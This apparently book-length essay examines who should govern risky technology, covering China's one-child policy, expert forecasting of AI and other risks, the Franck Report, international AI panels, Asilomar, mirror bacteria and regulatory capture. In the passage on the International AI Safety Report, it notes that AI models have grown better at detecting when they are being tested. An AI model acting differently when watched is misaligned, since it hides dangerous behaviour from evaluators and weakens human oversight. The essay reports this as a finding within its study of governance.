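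That figure assumed three births per woman, but the real rate was already lower and falling fast. On a rough calculation, assuming 2.75 births would cut the 2080 population by about a fifth, and a continued fall would cut it much further. The target of 700 million also depended on a value judgement. How many people a country should have depends partly on how its people want to live and what they would give up for it, and Song's equations could not measure the harm of a forced abortion.

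In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song's prestige and resources as a defence scientist let him redefine the population problem and persuade China's leaders to accept his solution. Her book *Just One Child* describes a handful of aerospace engineers who "hijacked" the policy. Marketplace's account of the book (2010) reports that Song "wowed" officials at key meetings with computer projections. His critics had less to impress officials with. The demographer Liang Zhongtang, who opposed the policy from the start, was self-taught and never attended college because the Cultural Revolution had closed the schools.

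Other scholars think Greenhalgh overstates Song's influence. Whyte, Wang and Cai write that the leadership was considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that Song's projections later gave it a scientific-sounding justification. *Population, Policy, and Politics* (Wang, Cai and Gu, 2013) also traces the idea to party leaders. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has compared Song's group to expert witnesses for a government that had already decided to prosecute. Liang, who took part in the discussions in 1980, agrees that Greenhalgh overstates the group's importance.

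The dates suggest that the critics are right about where the idea came from. Greenhalgh may still be right that Song made the policy faster and harsher, because some leaders doubted that a near-universal limit was workable until his projections helped to persuade them. Neither account is reassuring. In Greenhalgh's account, an engineer gained great influence over a subject outside his field because the leaders couldn't judge his work. In her critics' account, politicians used a scientist to make their own choice look necessary, which is the abuse Stern describes.

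The Chinese government announced the one-child policy in an open letter, not through legislation. In 1983, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. The following year, officials began to let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Whyte, Wang and Cai think a two-child limit could have lowered fertility further with far less suffering, and point out that China's East Asian neighbours reached very low birth rates through economic growth and voluntary programmes. Goodkind (2019) argues in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* that comparisons with other countries can understate how many births the limits prevented. But even a large reduction in births would not show that the policy was worth the suffering it caused.

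Song rose to head the state science commission in 1985, and the Jamaica Gleaner's commentary says that after 1989 he persuaded China's new leader, Jiang Zemin, to tighten the policy. The government kept the one-child limit until 2015. India's government ran a coercive sterilisation campaign in 1976, while it had suspended civil liberties, but voters voted it out at the next election, in 1977. The Chinese case is therefore a limited test of technocracy. Much of the damage came from a state that nobody could vote out, and politicians in such a state can do similar harm without help from scientists.

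### Whether scholars of existential risk hold unusual values

Scholars of existential risk study events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They don't govern, but some have advised governments, and their ideas have reached the United Nations. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a small group with unusual values has shaped the field. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of wellbeing, which favours a very large future population. Strong longtermists believe that effects on the far future can matter more than effects on people alive today.

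Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes total utilitarians, to show that these views are rare. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. This evidence is fairly thin because it describes philosophers and transhumanists, not the scholars whom Cremer and Kemp criticise. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas.

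Cremer and Kemp's more convincing point is that values can affect what counts as a risk. In his early work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Someone who accepts this has a reason to keep developing advanced AI despite its dangers, but someone who would be happy with the quieter future has a reason to stop. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and they want a wider public to deliberate about which risks to take.

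An earlier version of their paper started an argument among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. One of them, freedomandutility (2021), thought in *Technocracy vs populism* that following public opinion would bring in more moral views and protect against experts' self-interest, but that the public was more likely to be wrong. A commenter, Taymon, cited a poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. Taymon also thought that technocrats had been right more often than populists on historical questions whose moral answers are no longer disputed, and gave the example of William Wilberforce, who campaigned against slavery in the British Empire. Taymon admitted, though, that nobody had checked how typical such cases were.

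Looking for more systematic evidence, Daron Acemoglu and other economists studied the parts of Germany where French armies abolished guilds and feudal privileges around 1800. They found that these areas later grew faster. Taymon considered this very weak support for technocracy in general, which seems right. The French were removing privileges that had protected a few people and harmed many others, so the faster growth is little evidence of how well scientists would manage a new technology.

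A minority can notice a danger that others neglect. In August 2019, Weyl criticised effective altruists for focusing on "extremely unlikely" catastrophes, including biological ones. Covid-19 began to spread a few months later. Alexander notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, had by then spent almost $50 million on preparing for pandemics. But Open Philanthropy was spending donors' money and did not need the power to give anyone orders.

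Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view can be true, and that most people would agree extinction should be avoided. Their objection therefore has little force against a measure that makes extinction less likely and requires little sacrifice. It has much more force against one that requires a large sacrifice, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a defence against cheap weapons of mass destruction. Public deliberation would give a say to the people living under this surveillance, but not to future generations, who may have the most to lose if the precautions are too weak.

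Freedomandutility suggested that experts could try to persuade the public directly, as Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord did by writing popular books about existential risk. If they succeeded, it would matter less whether politicians listened to experts or to voters. Persuasion is slower than giving orders, but the next government would find it harder to drop a precaution that voters wanted.

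## How well scientists foresee and restrain dangerous technology

Scientists without political power can still influence what happens to a dangerous technology. They can forecast its effects, warn governments about it, or refuse to do the research that would create it. Scientists who do one of these well may do another badly. An accurate forecast is little use if nobody with power acts on it, and a biologist who clearly sees that an experiment is dangerous may still want to run it.

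### Tetlock's tests of expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing whether experts can predict political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The economist Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock gave the experts questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and Tetlock compared the ratings with what happened.

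The experts whose political forecasts Tetlock studied did slightly better than if they had given every outcome an equal chance, and far better than undergraduates, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, though popular accounts often claim they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But they had trouble beating people from other fields, even on questions about their own. Those Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas, had some real skill. The "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea, were much too sure of themselves, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. A scientist with a single confident theory of where a technology is heading will therefore probably forecast it poorly.

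Most of these forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. Tetlock also collected some longer ones in 1988 and 1997, which he could not fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock asked people to estimate the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various national borders would change.

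The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the two groups did about equally well, with specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092.

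All the forecasters were less accurate over longer periods, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. This may be because a bomb programme usually takes years and needs facilities that specialists know how to look for, whereas a single war can move a border. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, but AI and biotechnology change much faster than the list of nuclear powers.

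### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity from threats including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were specialists in these threats, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of short-range forecasts. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

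The two groups then spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, so a government that brings both groups together should not expect them to agree on an estimate. Specialists may be more worried because they know more, or because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. The tournament couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

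The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a forecasting tournament in which 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by 2025. It reports that specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both easily beat educated members of the public. Neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

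Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. In these cases specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study.

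### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a larger panel of AI experts every month. The panel's 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median member expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies predicted.

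People had solved only one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, when experts forecast whether AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median expert gave a 20% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was "thrilled" that it was solved, according to Quanta Magazine.

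Events with a 20% chance do happen, so this doesn't prove the forecasting was bad. Some experts may also have given a low figure because the prize's organisers wait at least two years after publication before they recognise a solution. But other forecasts fell behind too. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a test of an Anthropic model gave 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

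Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In a separate survey of what AI would achieve in 2025, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most of the other forecasts were also fairly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

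The panel's most recent estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

### Why short-range accuracy says little about the next century

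The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions and how much long-term danger they saw. Their accuracy so far therefore doesn't help in deciding whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to judge partly because a few years without one provide little evidence about which forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. Over a century, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10% by the first estimate and 63% by the second. But the chance of five years without one is 99.5% by the first and 95% by the second. After five such years, an observer who started with equal trust in both forecasters should favour the first by only about 1.05 to 1.

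Short-term forecasting questions test a different skill from foreseeing a catastrophe. Most things change slowly over a few years, which is why a rule of "no change" did so well in the tournament. A catastrophe would be a sharp break from the past, so someone who always predicts no change will miss it despite an excellent record up to then.

In Tetlock's long-range study, nuclear specialists in 1997 gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse with the same knowledge. For the full century, the two groups gave almost the same figure, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record gives no reason to prefer a different estimate for that period.

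Researchers can confirm forecasting skill only on questions whose answers they learn, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast. This limit also applies to AI forecasting tools, even though the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. An estimate of a 3% or 10% chance of extinction by 2100 is a reasonable way to record how worried informed people are, but a poor basis for a calculation that would give a different answer at 1%.

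### The Franck Report

Scientists have sometimes seen a long-term danger clearly. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the first atomic bombs, wrote a secret report for the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. The group, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics. It warned that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up.

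The group expected that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years. By the mid-1980s the two superpowers together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

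The report didn't change the decision. A committee that Stimson chaired had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but could not see Stimson. Four days later, a panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials were trying to defeat Japan quickly, while Franck's group was mainly worried about the decades afterwards. The group also could not appeal to Congress or the public, because the project was secret.

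They correctly forecast an arms race, but their proposal might not have prevented it. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the bomb, and Soviet scientists were working on one of their own. Foreseeing a danger is a different skill from knowing how to avoid it, which in this case depended on politics at least as much as on physics.

### Two international panels on AI

Scientists today have more official ways to warn governments about AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, nominated an advisory panel. Its members can comment, but the writers decide the content. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose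 AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them, but does not recommend particular policies.

The group published its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. In the second report, the experts warned that AI models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, which makes it harder to find dangerous behaviour before release.

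The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The UN selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer. They serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require it to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

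The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in April 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. They found that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do. They also described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

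Ressa said the panel included only findings that had broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule makes the report hard to dismiss, but it also tends to exclude the dangers experts disagree about, and the forecasting surveys show that they disagree most about the worst ones. A panel that requires consensus can't easily supply the disciplined speculation that Parson wants from risk assessors.

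The rule against prescribing policy has a similar drawback, because any government can accept every finding and do nothing. Scientific assessments of the ozone layer had more effect partly because governments had agreed in a treaty to use them when reviewing their controls. The rule does let governments with opposing interests accept the same document, and it keeps the scientists well away from technocracy. Even so, the United States objected to the UN panel, which has very little authority because it can only describe evidence. A US official said that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

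### The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA

Scientists have the most direct control over research they have not yet done. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, but some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks. Sundaram (2023) writes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that, as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

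The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. After three days the participants agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and researchers were to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments, including some with DNA from highly infectious organisms.

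These rules became official quickly because the US government paid for much of the research. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned them into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to get its funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them anyway. Over the next few years the agency relaxed them as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

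Asilomar is a good example of restraint that scientists could revise as they learned, but its scope was narrow. Sundaram notes that the participants left out biological warfare and gene therapy, and cites the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that they treated the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a few lawyers and one bioethicist. The omission of warfare was serious because the Soviet Union was then building a huge secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make germs resist antibiotics.

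Sundaram also asks whether the scientists were partly trying to head off stricter rules from outside. Outsiders did intervene in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council suspended some of the research in 1976 and asked a panel of residents to review it. The residents allowed the work to go ahead with a few extra precautions. Evidently, ordinary citizens could handle the question sensibly once someone had explained it to them.

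### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect it. If it escaped, it could spread irreversibly through people, animals and plants.

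The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new research showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They didn't want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which can make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Kate Adamala, a biologist in the group, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project.

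The 2024 group's proposal was more ambitious than Asilomar. The group wanted scientists to give up a whole goal, possibly forever, whereas Berg's group had asked for a pause in experiments that were about to happen, which ended within a year or so. The 2024 group also included experts in immunology, ecology and security, and considered deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

The timing made agreement easier because there were few jobs or profits to lose. Collingridge's dilemma is less troublesome when scientists can work out the main danger from basic biology and no industry yet depends on the technology.

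Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits should be, and found it harder to agree as the discussion came closer to useful work. A mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some researchers think the warning exaggerates the danger, because a mirror bacterium might struggle to find food it could digest. The 2024 group replied that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so mirror bacteria could eat them too.

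AI researchers have had less success with restraint. In March 2023 Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. None of the leading companies paused. They had far more money at stake than the biologists, and faced competitors who were unlikely to stop.

### The case for scientific self-governance

Sundaram argues that people too often think of governing science as a choice between strict state control and leaving scientists alone. Researchers also shape a technology through training, professional codes and laboratory habits. These influences can work before a danger is clear enough for a law, and they reach everyday decisions that inspectors don't see.

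Sundaram's most surprising example is "DIY biology", which people do in community laboratories outside universities and companies. She interviewed people in these laboratories and found that many screen new members, encourage them to work in pairs and require them to follow a code of ethics. Outsiders, by contrast, often imagine lone amateurs making viruses in garages. An accident would damage the whole movement's reputation, so members have a strong reason to be careful, but also to appear careful, which means the interviews should be treated with some caution. These laboratories must also obey national safety laws, so their good behaviour does not show how well self-governance works on its own.

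Research on dangerous pathogens, where self-restraint would matter most, is less encouraging. Sundaram finds that scientists in this field do little work on wider ethical questions beyond following the legal safety rules, and says that concerns about safety and security have usually come from outside the field.

Scientists' careers help to explain the difference. A doctoral student who doubts whether an experiment is wise usually depends on a supervisor for money, equipment and a reference, and the supervisor needs results to win the next grant. Sundaram reports that established scientists, too, are often uneasy about voicing private fears. The journalist Richard Fisher says in an interview with Tsubaki (2020), in *A scientist's opinion*, that many scientific projects last for decades, but constant pressure to publish and to produce commercially useful work can shorten a scientist's time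 horizon. Only some scientists have secure jobs that protect them from these pressures, and they usually get them late in their careers.

Funding creates a further conflict. Businesses and the military pay for most research, and Sundaram gives the example of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which provides more than £8.5 million to over 50 universities. She wants scientists to be more selective about whose money they accept. She also suggests teaching all science students about extreme risks and having many scientists sign public pledges together, so that no one has to speak up alone. Both measures would cost little money and could help, particularly if universities protect junior researchers who object. But a scientist who turns down a grant loses the money immediately, and another laboratory may take it.

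Professional norms can be very effective when most harm comes from careless work, because each laboratory that improves makes accidents rarer. They are much weaker when one laboratory could cause irreversible harm. If 100 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 37%. To stop a laboratory that went ahead, somebody would need the power to withhold its funding, cut off its supplies or close it down.

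## The case for companies and states governing together

The case for joint governance is that it combines the authority of states with the technical knowledge of companies. A state can cut off a laboratory's funding or close it down, but its officials often rely on the people who build a technology to explain what it can do. Companies usually understand their own products much better than officials do, but they can't force a careless competitor to stop.

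### What counts as multi-stakeholder governance

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which states, companies and other affected groups each have a recognised role. A treaty between governments or a trade association doesn't qualify, because each includes only one kind of participant. The participants must also regard the issue as a public matter and share authority under agreed procedures, so that no one participant can simply give orders to the rest.

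The parties need not share authority equally. At the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. In another arrangement, companies might draft a rule that a government has to approve and a consumer group can appeal against.

Several other arrangements look similar to joint governance by companies and states. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who writes the rules, who can veto them and who enforces them.

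| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who can veto it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The state, after hearing other views | The state | The state |
| Self-regulation | An industry or profession | Its own members | The industry or profession |
| Co-regulation | Companies and the state, or companies with the state's approval | The state, and sometimes the companies | The state, often after companies have tried first |
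| Public-private partnership | A state and a company, as terms of a contract | Either side, before signing | The courts, against the two parties only |
| Multi-stakeholder governance | States, companies and other affected groups | Any group to which the procedure gives a veto | A state, a joint body or the members themselves |

A public-private partnership usually builds or runs something, such as a hospital, and its terms bind only the partners. Co-regulation can involve just companies and a state. It becomes multi-stakeholder governance when other affected groups gain a role in making the rules, and both count as joint governance.

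Scholte (2020), in *Multistakeholderism*, describes companies and states handling global risks together as a major alternative, and sometimes a challenge, to agreements between governments. But Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, complains that the term "multi-stakeholder" is so crude that processes with little openness or participation have adopted it. Involving a variety of participants also doesn't mean that they govern together. For example, Chinese technology companies, state bodies and universities in several countries all contributed to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), but they could only make recommendations.

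### The argument in four premises

The argument for joint governance runs as follows:

1. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge and do most of the building.
2. States have the power to compel, and can bind all competitors at once.
3. Neither can govern the technology well alone.
4. A joint arrangement can combine these strengths without the companies controlling it.

The first premise is truer of advanced AI than of dangerous pathogens, which people often study in public laboratories. The second is true only within a state's borders, but it matters a great deal there, because a company that wants to be careful may fear losing business to a less careful one. Anthropic gave a reason like this for dropping its promise to pause, and a law that made its competitors pause too would have weakened that excuse.

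Limited liability and competition explain why companies govern badly alone, but states that rely on orders and punishment also have problems. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes how companies exploit loopholes and officials write ever more specific rules to close them. Inspectors end up looking for simple, visible violations and miss the underlying problem. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly when technology changes fast.

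The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Before testing it, it helps to see how joint governance is supposed to work.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies sometimes write rules for themselves because they fear a government will write stricter ones. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to command. The threat can also persuade reluctant companies to join a voluntary scheme, since a law would apply to them even if they refused.

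Suppose voluntary safety rules would cost an industry $6 million a year and a law would cost it $10 million. If the companies expect an 80% chance of a law unless they act, doing nothing has an expected cost of $8 million, so the voluntary rules are cheaper. But if politicians then turn to other matters and the chance of a law falls to 20%, abandoning the rules has an expected cost of only $2 million, so the companies have a reason to let them lapse.

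Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found a similar pattern in two European industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate their own effects on the environment. Once they had averted the legislation, they kept their promises under a much weaker threat. The two industries performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives.

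Even at the start, a credible threat to legislate doesn't always work. Meyer studied intermodal transport, in which goods travel by more than one means, such as lorry and train. Companies believed the European Commission's threat, and European institutions had fairly high control over the industry's own rule-making, but the threat still didn't have the expected effect.

For a danger that lasts decades, the more serious problem is probably that the threat of stricter law fades. A legislature could pass the stricter law in advance and have it take effect on a fixed date unless independent inspectors find that the industry has met its targets. The threat would then survive a loss of political interest, although a later legislature could still repeal the law.

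### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes the steps in order: advice, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. They form a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. The softer steps work only if the regulator is able and willing to take the harshest one.

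Persuasion costs regulators less than prosecution, and a mining inspector who always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Persuasion also suits managers who want to do the right thing. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite often saw nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the regulator never took legal action. Treating such managers as criminals may destroy their goodwill, but other managers will exploit a regulator who trusts everyone.

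Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This is only one official's impression, but if it is even roughly right, a few visible punishments mostly affect companies that are never punished.

The regulator can also take more control over who writes the rules. Under "enforced self-regulation", each company writes rules suited to its own work, and the state approves them and enforces them if the company doesn't. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite recognised in his 1982 article on this idea what businesses can contribute, while keeping the state central in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

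The political scientist John Scholz used a game to explain why persuasion and punishment work better together. In the game, a company can meet the aim of a pollution rule or evade the rule, and the regulator can be flexible or insist on every detail. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his figures for the sulphur removed each year and the cost to the company.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
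|---|---|---|
| Company meets the aim | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If both follow these incentives, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

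The regulator and the company can escape this result if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Under a "tit for tat" strategy, the regulator stays flexible while the company cooperates, becomes strict when it cheats, and forgives it when it cooperates again. A company that starts to evade saves $1 million in the first year but then pays an extra $1 million every year that the dispute lasts. It gains from a lasting dispute only if it values money in each year less than half as much as money in the year before.

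### How large a fine has to be

A penalty also has to be large enough to deter companies that might not get caught. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and inspectors catch 20% of the companies that leave it out. A company that cares only about money compares the $10 million with a fifth of the fine, so the fine must exceed $50 million. If companies share test results and accident reports, and inspectors then catch 50%, a fine of just over $20 million is enough.

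This matters most for smaller companies, because one with $30 million in assets could pay the second fine but not the first. Delaying the fine removes much of the benefit. If the fine arrives ten years after the violation and the company discounts at 7% a year, it has to exceed about $39 million even when inspectors catch half of all violations.

A company has a reason to withhold information that would help a regulator punish it. The regulator can require disclosure by law, or reduce the penalty for violations that companies report themselves. Reduced penalties bring in more information, but they also deter fewer violations, so the regulator can't reduce them very far.

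### Regulatory capture

The most familiar objection to the fourth premise is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who saw state power as a potential resource or threat to every industry. A large company might welcome expensive safety tests, for instance, if smaller rivals couldn't afford them.

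Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016), policymakers increasingly rely on industry for data and for cooperation in devising policy, and well-organised interest groups can exploit this reliance. This complicates the case for governing together, because companies' knowledge is also the main reason to include them.

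Conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also make capture easier. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that regulators were more likely to cooperate than to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning, and when many inspectors had worked in that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that these findings could show either healthy cooperation or capture. Agencies often protect themselves by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, but this makes it harder for inspectors and companies to build trust or find better solutions.

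Reiss (2012) thinks critics should stop using "capture" as an insult and investigate when close ties help the public and when they harm it. For example, industry can help a regulator avoid unintended damage. Ayres and Braithwaite go further, arguing that a little capture can be good. In Scholz's game, a strict regulator demands another 25 tons from a company that is already cooperating, which costs the company an extra $2 million, while a regulator that cares about the company's costs may not make that demand.

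The same sympathy can also lead a regulator to tolerate cheating. Suppose removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public, and being strict with an evading company removes another 25 tons but costs the company another $2 million. If the regulator gives weight *w* to the company's costs and 1 − *w* to the public benefit, it will be strict only if 1 − *w* is greater than 2*w*, so *w* must be less than a third. With these figures, a regulator sympathetic enough to stop making unreasonable demands will also ignore evasion.

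Ayres and Braithwaite propose training regulators to regard both as failures of professional conduct. That may well help, but it depends on the culture of an agency whose staff may have come from the industry and may hope to return to it.

### Unequal resources and unclear accountability

Companies can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting, while a campaign group may have one overworked volunteer. Companies can also hide evidence or make their operations look more complicated than they are. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued that small, well-organised interests tend to win real benefits while the wider public gets symbolic ones. For example, people may celebrate a new law and discover ten years later that nobody has enforced it.

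Joint rule-making can also obscure who is to blame when a rule fails. A minister can point out that the industry's experts approved a safety test, and the company can reply that it passed the test the minister adopted. Giving one minister final approval would make responsibility clearer, but the other groups would lose any veto, which would bring the arrangement closer to ordinary consultation.

### People who have no seat

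Taggart and Abraham, in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, describe multi-stakeholder governance as a norm that everyone who affects a global problem, or is affected by it, ought to help deal with it. No arrangement can fully meet this standard for long-term risk, because many of the people affected are not yet born. Someone alive today could represent them, but they could not choose that person or complain about the results.

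Most living people would take part only through organisations that claim to speak for them. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article by Ayres and Braithwaite, discusses two democratic ways to choose those organisations. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers suggested that political parties could say in their election programmes which groups they would include. Philippe Schmitter proposed that every citizen receive vouchers to give to groups they support. The vouchers would fund the groups' work, and the state could give seats to the groups that received the most vouchers.

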